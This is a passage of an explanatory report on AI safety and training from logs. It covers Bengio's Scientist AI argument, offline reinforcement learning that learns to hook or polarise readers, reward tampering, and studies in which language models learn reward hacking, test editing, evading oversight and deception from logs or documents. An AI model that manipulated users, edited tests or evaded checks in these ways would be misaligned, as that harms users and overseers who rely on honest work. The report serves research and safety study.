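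Inner optimisers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to reach some goal, raise a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues reply that either a dangerous one's goal must appear in the system's explanations for its answers, or the optimiser must make the coordinated errors that R_shell already counts. However, a single hidden goal is an efficient way to coordinate thousands of errors. If the most capable predictors tended to contain this kind of search, training for accuracy could favour it without any signal about consequences, and C_bad would be large. Bengio and colleagues include concentration through capability and fit to the data in C_bad, but nothing in their proof keeps C_bad small.

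Both factors are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Sampling random networks would reveal little about the low-loss bands, where a useful predictor would end up, because random networks almost never land there. They also suggest techniques from statistical physics for estimating such rare cases.

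Testers would also struggle to establish invariance from a predictor's answers, because they would first have to find a relabelling that preserves the prior and moves the event they care about. Checking the training code is more promising. One of the paper's requirements is that the objective be an average of losses on separate questions, weighted so that a question and its relabelled version count equally. According to Bengio and colleagues, such an objective automatically satisfies invariance.

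A simpler result about the limit of training does not require C_bad to be small. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior with its guardrail is safe, then the deployed system becomes safe too. This result does not cover predictors whose training stops early. It also assumes that many answers, each acceptable alone, do not add up to serious harm.

R_shell also describes randomly initialised networks, so the argument doesn't cover a language model that has already learned from ordinary text and may have picked up goals from it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee, although he expects it to improve honesty. LawZero plans to try it because it costs much less. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that companies could adopt soonest. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes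 the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections to the wider programme

Some published criticism predates the theorem and addresses the first version of the programme, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents. An online essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a predictor can give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, for example, it might recommend building an agent to do the job. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the predictor recognises the harm. Bengio accepts that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. He now wants to build agents this way himself. He would train the part that proposes actions together with the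 guardrail, so that this part doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents.

The essay also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replied that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author answered that the result would be an index of human knowledge and not a scientist. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from records of what others did and what followed. That seems right when someone has already run the relevant experiment. For example, the short-video platform's randomised bedtime campaign is causal evidence for anyone who reads its records. Where nobody has run the experiment, the predictor has to stay uncertain. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this, and say that it would average over two equally supported theories without trying to settle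 which is right. Bengio would leave the choice of new experiments to a separate system built on top of the predictor.

This may put the Scientist AI behind systems that are free to explore, as the essay predicts. Bengio expects the opposite because he thinks explicit causal reasoning will help the predictor in unfamiliar situations, but in the interview he presented this as something LawZero still had to show. Another concern in the essay is that human text would bring malicious characters back into the model. Marking statements by source is meant to address this, and Bengio and colleagues list testing it as future work.

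### After the first training run

The guarantee covers one training run. Suppose the newspaper's editors consult such a predictor about their readers for a year. They act on its answers, some readers change, and the website logs the results. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add such records to a larger dataset for a later run, and Bengio said in the interview that the predictor would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new observations.

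The larger dataset is fixed during the second run, just as the first one was during the first run, so the theorem can apply again. But the first predictor's influence on readers is now in the past, which every relabelling leaves unchanged, so invariance in the second run doesn't limit that influence. Neither run rewards the first predictor for influencing readers, as long as the developers don't use deployment results to decide which predictors to keep. The first predictor could still undermine the second run's premises, because the argument needs data that nobody has shaped to steer the posterior, and a year of the predictor's answers may have changed what people do and write.

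## How reinforcement learning from logs can still produce a tampering policy

Bengio and colleagues' conditions forbid any training signal that favours a predictor because of the predicted effects of deploying it. Offline reinforcement learning breaks that rule by design. Suppose the newspaper's engineers use last year's log to train a recommender to maximise clicks over a whole year of visits, rather than to predict each click. For every front page the recommender might show, training estimates how many clicks would follow, and it favours policies for which this estimate is high.

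In the diagram for supervised prediction, the path from the parameters through the readers ended in next year's log, which lay outside the training objective. Under the long-run objective J(π), it ends in the quantity that training maximises:

θ → front pages from Monday → readers → later clicks

The log is as fixed as before, but the engineers compute something different from it.

The "as if" claim in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on safety frameworks also applies to policies trained offline, so the deployed recommender acts as though it still earned its training reward. That was reassuring for a supervised predictor, but it is a concern here because the training reward includes clicks that the recommender can gain by changing readers. From Monday on, the recommender acts in the environment that computes its reward, and Everitt and colleagues write in their later paper on reward tampering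 that tampering can occur when a policy does this.

### A calm reader and a hooked reader

Suppose every reader is either calm or hooked, and at each visit the recommender puts either a quality article or clickbait at the top of the page. A calm reader clicks a quality article with probability 0.5 and clickbait with probability 0.3. A hooked reader clicks a quality article with probability 0.2 and clickbait with probability 0.9. Showing a quality article leaves either kind of reader calm, and showing clickbait leaves either kind hooked. Readers would not endorse being hooked, so a recommender that hooks them to get clicks is manipulating them.

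Last year's editors chose between the two kinds of article at random, so the log has plenty of records of each kind for each type of reader. *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, uses such records to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. It repeatedly sets each estimate to the average, over the matching records, of

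r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available at the next visit. The log supplies r and s′, so the method does not need to act.

Take a discount γ of 0.9 and start all the estimates at zero. After one pass, they equal the click probabilities, and quality leads clickbait by 0.5 to 0.3 for the calm reader. The next pass adds the value of one further visit. Clickbait now scores 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11 and quality 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so clickbait is already ahead. The estimates finally settle at these values:

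| Reader | Article | Click probability | Reader afterwards | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Quality | 0.5 | Calm | 8.06 |
| Calm | Clickbait | 0.3 | Hooked | 8.40 |
| Hooked | Quality | 0.2 | Calm | 7.76 |
| Hooked | Clickbait | 0.9 | Hooked | 9.00 |

A hooked reader who sees only clickbait is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 discounted clicks, so hooking a calm reader is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. Showing the calm reader a quality article first and clickbait from the next visit on is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 8.06. Showing them only quality articles forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The learned policy therefore hooks every calm reader at the first visit and keeps them hooked.

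None of the editors followed this strategy. Their random choices earned an average of 0.475 clicks per visit, and the log need not contain any reader who saw clickbait for a week. Q-learning can still find the strategy by combining the record of one reader becoming hooked with the record of another staying hooked. Behaviour cloning would instead have copied the editors' random choices.

A recommender that predicts only the next click would show calm readers quality articles, which they click with probability 0.5, compared with 0.3 for clickbait. It would therefore hook nobody. But it would keep showing clickbait to readers the editors had already hooked, because those readers click it with probability 0.9, compared with 0.2 for quality articles.

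How far ahead must a learner look before hooking pays? Showing a calm reader clickbait loses 0.2 clicks now and gains 0.4 at every later visit, compared with showing quality articles throughout. It pays when

0.4 · (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.4 · γ / (1 − γ) > 0.2,

which simplifies to γ > 1/3. At that threshold, a click at the next visit counts for a third of a click today, which is very short-sighted. Researchers often set γ at 0.99 or higher. Nor does hooking have to work as well as it does here. With γ at 0.9, it pays as soon as hooked readers click clickbait more than about 52 percent of the time.

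### Gaps in the log

If we now delete every record in which a calm reader saw clickbait, the only hooked readers left in the log are those who were already hooked when they arrived from other websites. Hooking a calm reader is still worth 8.4 clicks, but the log no longer *covers* that action, meaning it has no examples of it. The policy then depends on how the learner treats actions that are missing from the log.

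Suppose a learner keeps its estimates in a table and starts them all at zero. It never updates the missing estimate, for showing clickbait to a calm reader, so it shows that reader quality articles, which it values at 5. If the estimates start at 10 instead, the missing one stays at 10 and the learner chooses clickbait. The error also affects its choices for readers whom the log does cover. For a hooked reader, a quality article now scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, slightly more than clickbait's 9.18, because it leads back to the calm state, where the uncorrected estimate is 10.

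Neural networks fill gaps in the logs by extrapolating from similar records. Suppose a very simple model assumes that the type of reader and the type of article each add a fixed amount to the probability of a click. Hooked readers' click probability is 0.7 higher for clickbait than for quality articles, so the model adds 0.7 to the calm readers' 0.5 and predicts that they click clickbait with probability 1.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, but a program that only ranks articles would still use this prediction. Even the recommender that looks one click ahead would then show calm readers clickbait and hook them by mistake, though its objective gave it no reason to.

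This kind of mistake is called *extrapolation error*. A learner that could act would soon correct it, because the expected clicks would not arrive. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested how much that correction matters in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of agents on Atari games with the same type of network and the same data in the same order, but only one agent in each pair chose the actions. The other, passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was good enough for its partner. Across 57 games, the two agents came to favor different actions in more than 75 percent of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training. Passive agents did better when their partners took more random actions, which improved the data's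 coverage.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as a form of reward hacking when a policy chooses an unlogged action because of a bad extrapolation. This isn't tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the policy alters neither the reward function nor its inputs, but the harm to a calm reader is the same.

The reward may also be an extrapolation. Many logs contain no rewards, only people's choices between pairs of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the common practice of fitting a network to such choices and inferring from it a proxy reward, which the agent then optimises. A frozen reward model is safe from tampering during training, but it may be wrong about outcomes unlike those in the log. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a good fit to the log doesn't guarantee accurate rewards, because optimisation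 moves the policy towards responses that the reward model was not fitted on.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly. One version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records of that action in that situation. An action with no records gets the lowest possible value, so the calm reader gets quality articles.

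This protects calm readers only while the log has almost no examples of hooking. Suppose the penalty for a row of the table with n records is 10/√n, and the other three rows have enough records that their penalties are negligible. Hooking a calm reader then scores 8.4 − 10/√n, while showing quality articles forever scores 5. Hooking scores higher once the penalty falls below 3.4, which takes nine records. A recommender that accidentally hooks a few readers this year will add such records to the next training log.

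### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can influence a policy so strongly that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on logs from simulated robots. Besides the true reward, they tried three wrong ones: zero for everything, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One robot, the hopper, has to move forward as fast as it can without falling over. Another, the half-cheetah, has to run, but failure never ends its runs early, so all the recorded ones have the same length.

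These are average scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic methods, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Log | Score of the log itself | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, middling policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, middling and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

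When trained on the log from a middling policy, agents rewarded for moving backwards and falling over did better than agents given the true reward. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps in a run, compared with an average of 457 in the log.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how the log was collected. A hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the log contains nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic learner treats the unknown as very bad and avoids actions that lead to it, even many steps later. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward, right or wrong, while staying in situations and actions that the log covers. They call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the log is good, even a wrong reward will produce good behaviour.

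The other two rows of the table show how this can fail. The mixed log came from many different policies, so the learner could stay within it in many ways and needed a correct reward to choose among them. In the half-cheetah log, good and bad runs were equally long, so avoiding an early end did not favour the good ones. The result also depends on the learning method. CQL, another popular offline method, was trained on a log of middling performance by a two-legged walking robot. It scored 81.4 with the true reward, but between 1 and 15 with the wrong rewards.

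Two details of the set-up limit what we can conclude about safety from the successes. When training with the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the records of the falls themselves from the hopper and walker logs, because otherwise a learner could have fallen and still stayed within the log. They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each log and reward, from up to four settings, by running the trained agents and comparing their true scores. The true reward therefore influenced the choice of settings, although the training runs did not use it.

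Deleting the harmful records and then training pessimistically could itself serve as a safety method. Li and colleagues tried this with ATAC on 16 tasks from a benchmark that counts unsafe events. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's limit on nine tasks, though only barely on one of them. On the four circling tasks, it exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

At the newspaper, the survival instinct could work against readers. A reader's history ends when they cancel the subscription. If hooked readers cancel less often, they will have the longest histories in the log, and pessimism would push the learner towards hooking people even if every click had a reward of zero. Li and colleagues warn that in such cases, where the bias in the data conflicts with the designers' intentions, even the right reward would not lead to the right behaviour.

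It is also unclear whether pessimism during offline training helps if developers later let the model learn online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model offline at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version online against a learned reward while measuring its accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146.

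The evidence for a general rule is weak, because three results would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to conservative training making the model's answers less varied, but they measured almost equal variety in the three versions before the online phase. Their result is little more than a reason not to assume that a cautious offline phase makes later online training safe.

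### Changing opinions that the log does not record

The clickbait example assumes that the log marks which readers are hooked, but real logs record clicks rather than states of mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, ask whether a recommender can still learn to change something it never observes. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics next.

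They therefore add the user's opinions to the causal diagram as a hidden variable, which creates the path

recommendation → opinions → later clicks → reward.

They call user tampering *learnable* if changing opinions would raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect opinions. The reward function still counts clicks correctly, so they classify this as tampering with how the environment responds, not with the reward function. Several of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues proposed for reward-function tampering therefore do not apply.

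Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested a Q-learning agent on simulated users. In each run it recommended 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for instance, started with a 0.4 probability of clicking left-wing articles and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two kinds. Showing such a user a right-wing article tended to raise the probability of later clicks on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised. The agent observed only how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked.

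With a discount of 0.999, the agent learned a strategy in three phases. It first tested which way a user leaned. It then showed left-leaning users mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked them. In the second half of the run, it switched to left-wing articles, which these users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. For the centrist user, whom no article could polarise in this simulation, the agent largely followed the user's existing tastes. It used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

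Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulator, so the experiment can't measure how strong it is in real people. It does show that a learner can find and use such an effect without observing opinions. The learned policy earned about as much as a simple rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because of this, since training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a much safer one was nearly as good. The comparison also suggests that a developer in this setting would have given up little by choosing the safer policy.

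The agent learned by acting in the simulator, not from a log. But the Q-learning update uses only the situation, action, reward and next situation, wherever they come from, so enough records of random recommendations to the same users would lead to the same values. This could take a very large number of records, since they would have to cover the many combinations of articles and clicks that can arise over 30 steps.

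Kasirzadeh and Evans attribute the risk to combining two design choices. The algorithm estimates how a recommendation affects the success of later ones, and the designers define success as engagement. In the clickbait example, a learner with a discount factor below 1/3 gives later success too little weight for the first choice to matter, and it does not manipulate calm readers.

### Tampering that no record contains

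In all these cases the learner had data on the effects of influence, or extrapolated badly. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable planner could work out how to tamper without having seen an example. Suppose designers send an agent a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to infer what satisfied them. The agent could hypothesize that its goal is whatever satisfied the designers, or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward was sent every time.

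Their agent learns its goal from rewards and plans in an environment that it does not fully know, but the same ambiguity arises in a fixed log. Suppose each click at the newspaper adds 1 to a counter in a database, and the engineers use the counter as the reward. The reward might stand for readers' clicks or for the number in the database. Nobody edited the database last year, so each record has the same probability under both hypotheses, and by Bayes' rule the log doesn't change their prior odds. A planner whose world model also covers databases, perhaps because its training data included technical manuals, could predict that editing the counter would produce the maximum reward if the second hypothesis is true.

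Whether editing is worth the risk depends on how probable that hypothesis is. Say the planner can earn 9 by showing clickbait to a hooked reader, as before. Editing the counter at every visit is worth 10 if the number is the goal and nothing if clicks are, so it pays only if the first hypothesis has a probability above 0.9. A planner that still receives rewards can do better by editing once and checking. If the reward goes up, it continues and earns 10. If not, it returns to clickbait after one wasted visit, for a total of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With p as the probability that the number is the goal, the test pays when

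10p + 8.1(1 − p) > 9,

which holds for any p above about 0.47. A frozen policy that receives no reward after deployment cannot run the test. Here, then, offline training makes tampering less attractive without ruling it out.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's continued survival. In their paper's abstract, they make the argument conditional on "a few assumptions", several of which critics can question.

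The paper assumes that the agent has a way to tamper with its reward. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, Towards AI's summary of the paper, points out that this assumption fails for systems with a restricted set of actions, although internet access would greatly widen that set. A recommender that can only put stories in order cannot edit a database, but it can still show clickbait. The restriction therefore protects much better against tampering with the counter than against manipulating readers. The paper also assumes that an advanced agent would probably beat the people guarding the reward if winning is possible at all, but designers may be able to make it impossible.

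A more basic objection is that a trained system need not aim at reward. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and a comparison to evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many use contraception, so selection for a quantity does not always produce a creature that pursues it. Similarly, training might leave a policy with habits that used to earn reward but no representation of reward. This objection seems strong for a network that maps situations directly to actions, but it is much weaker for a planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because its designers built it to pursue reward.

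The argument also assumes that the learner's prior does not strongly favour the intended goal. It could, for example, if the training data included the engineers' own account of what the counter was for. The planner must also rely on its world model's predictions about actions that nobody in the log ever took, whereas a pessimistic learner would assign those actions a low value. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion, short-sightedness and imitation as remedies, but have concerns about all three.

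Most of this reasoning is unnecessary if the log already contains tampering. If someone at the newspaper had repeatedly inflated the counter, and the log recorded the edits as actions, Q-learning could estimate their value directly from the records. The penalty for rare actions would shrink with each additional edit in the log. A language model fine-tuned on records of cheating may learn to cheat by copying them, even without the rewards.

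## What language models learn from logs that contain cheating

Suppose the newspaper's engineers also want a coding assistant. They *fine-tune* a language model, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset, here a log of their programmers' work last year. Each record holds a task x and the code y that a programmer submitted. In some records, the programmer couldn't fix a failing program and edited the test instead.

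Fine-tuning lowers

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ),

where p(y | x; θ) is the probability the model gives to the recorded code. No reward appears in this formula. If programmers edited the test in a share q of the records for some kind of task, and the model edits it with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. The model that fits the log best therefore edits tests as often as the programmers did. Training still gives it no reason to influence the log. It learns to tamper because the log contains tampering.

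This calculation covers only tasks like those in the log, and the assistant's behaviour on other tasks depends on how it generalises. It may have learned only a specific behaviour, so that it edits tests when a program fails but otherwise behaves normally. It may have learned a general disposition to cheat or deceive, and so do this on tasks unlike any in the log, for example by inventing a source for an article. Or it may pursue reward, working out what the grader measures and choosing whatever scores highest. Changing the grader helps to identify this last case, because a model that pursues reward should stop cheating when cheating no longer raises its score.

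### Transcripts of cheating

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that did not cheat. They then asked both models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both models scored 0 percent.

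Narrower tests did show a difference. The model trained on cheating was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, make up facts about events after its training data ended, and remove safety checks that blocked its objective. Wang and colleagues describe the increases as substantial. The model went beyond copying the cheating in its logs, since a question about recent events contains no test to edit. These results suggest a disposition to deceive, though not a general wish to do harm. They are weak evidence about whether the model pursues reward, because most of these questions offered none.

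The same team found much broader effects from training on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They attribute this to the many kinds of character that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Strengthening a reckless character makes the recorded bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also strengthens that character's other habits. Artificially strengthening one internal feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made GPT-4o misaligned. The feature was more active in the model trained on cheating than in its control, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

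*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* comes closer to testing for the pursuit of reward. Its prompts state exactly how a program will compute the reward. In one task, a drone surveys a burnt warehouse and earns a point for each hot spot in its images. It can light new fires with a welding torch, then delete the torch from the flight log before a script checks for it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 answers that earned the highest reward, either by cheating or, where cheating didn't work, by doing the task honestly. They intended all the cheating in these answers to cause only minor harm.

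On tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight, the share of successful cheats rose from 28 to 78 percent. When the training tasks contained no oversight, and so no examples of evading it, the share still rose from 23 to 50 percent. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant increase in that second experiment.

The model evaded a check that never appeared in training, as we would expect if it pursued reward. But the prompts told it that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and explained the scoring rule, so it may have been acting out the role they suggested. Some of the increase could also come from practice with the unusual command format, because the only baseline was the untuned model and only successful cheats counted. The dataset included tasks where cheating could not increase the reward, to separate reward pursuit from other bad behaviour. Human checkers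 found that only 16 of 25 such tasks worked as intended, compared with 22 of 25 tasks where cheating could increase the reward.

### A log with about one percent cheating

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) also trained models on deliberate demonstrations of cheating, and concluded that hacking harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) points out that most of those demonstrations were curated. Its own experiment used the small amount of cheating that got into a log by accident.

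Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change both. They followed the common practice of keeping only attempts that passed the test, which discards honest failures but keeps successful cheating. Of the 15,599 attempts they kept, about 1.2 percent, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

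Other models fine-tuned on this log almost never cheated at first, as expected if p = q. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during this training. Without the fine-tuning, neither had learned to cheat under the same reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, even with the fine-tuning.

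Models seem to learn cheats from logs that they often wouldn't find by trial and error. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models trained only with reinforcement learning learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated by overriding the test, one of the methods in o4-mini's logs. A smaller model that discovered cheating without the logs changed the target number instead. The two models differ in size, so the logs may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

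Fine-tuning alone thus produced at most a rare copied behaviour, but wider effects appeared after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers that relied on cheating rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent. The model cheated by hard-coding answers to visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a disposition to exploit graders rather than one technique. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models that learned to cheat purely by reinforcement learning acquired narrower strategies, which were tied to particular contexts and generalised little beyond easy opportunities for reward.

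### Documents that only describe cheating

A log can also affect a model's behaviour without containing any cheating to copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about Claude. One set claimed that Claude always exploits its reward when it can, and the other claimed that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained examples of it. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing phone review from unimpressive specifications.

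| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest test model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The "always" documents raised cheating in every model except the second largest, an exception Hu and colleagues could not explain. The comparison between the two sets of documents is a strong control because it shows that the models responded to the documents' claims and not just to their subject.

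The documents contained no cheating to imitate, so copying cannot explain these results. Instead, the models acquired a disposition to act more like the Claude that the documents described. Their reasoning about reward looks like evidence that they were pursuing it, but it could also be part of the same character, since the documents described Claude as reasoning this way.

The worst behaviour, trying to overwrite a Python test, remained rare. After light further training on answer formatting, the Haiku model trained on the "always" documents did this in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model trained on neither set. More realistic further training removed this difference, along with nearly all the added deception. Hu and colleagues also used an unusually large amount of such text, 150 million tokens (word pieces) for the "always" set, and placed it at the end of the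 model's original training.

Training on descriptions of cheating may make a model more likely to cheat even when the descriptions are labelled as false. The informal *Research note on negated reward hacking* describes training Qwen3-30B on documents about three coding exploits, either as written or with warnings that the content was untrue. Both versions taught the model about the exploits and made it more likely to cheat during later reinforcement learning, although it mostly hard-coded test answers and did not use the exploits from the documents. This is weak evidence, with only two runs per condition, but it is a reason to test Bengio and colleagues' plan to mark claims by source before relying on it, even though their plan involves far more than warnings.

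Misalignment was not consistently high across runs in either this experiment or the UK AI Security Institute's *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which combined similar documents with reinforcement learning.

### Filtering out the cheating

Deleting the cheating before training worked in *Countdown-Code*. Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic of every attempt, removed the 1.2 percent that involved cheating, and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. This filtering required an exact check for correct answers, which most logs don't allow.

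A model can cheat more after training on a log that contains only honest answers. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding tasks that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to treat special cases separately. It cheated in 28 percent of its answers. They kept 146 honest answers, checking many by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them without the instruction to pass the tests. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated more than before. A control model trained on similar honest answers with the instruction left in cheated less.

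The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. Training on it probably taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked. The team didn't fine-tune on the final answers alone, which would have checked this explanation. Training on the filtered data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, but less than training on the control data did. According to a summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also removed the episodes with cheating from their transcripts, but models fine-tuned on the rest still became misaligned.

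Deleting suspicious reasoning as well may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that looks unrelated to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. They compare the student with another copy trained on numbers from a teacher that wasn't given the prompt. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the data in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, but the student still acquired the preference.

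Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters, θ₀. In simplified form, suppose the trait comes from a small change Δ to the teacher's parameters. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

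Δ · η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about, and it usually moves the student closer. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters, because its derivatives then differ too.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, but later work found some. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small Pythia models on filtered numbers. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

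| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without shared starting parameters, but it is far stronger when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Companies often create this situation by training a new version of a model on outputs from an earlier version built on the same base.

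The numbers were also more related to the trait than they looked. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared with the same frequencies. These produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another model family.

Training on ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased other texts. Training a student model on these paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

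*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour passed from a teacher agent to a student trained on the teacher's filtered action records. In some conditions the filter deleted most of the teacher's output, which could itself have skewed what remained. With larger models the filter kept most of the data, and the behaviour still transferred.

Such data may leave detectable traces. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the wording of suspect and clean answers to identify the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had produced the data, but only 0.46 when they didn't. Keeping records of where data came from and testing the model that produced it would therefore help.

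### Changing the prompts or adding good data

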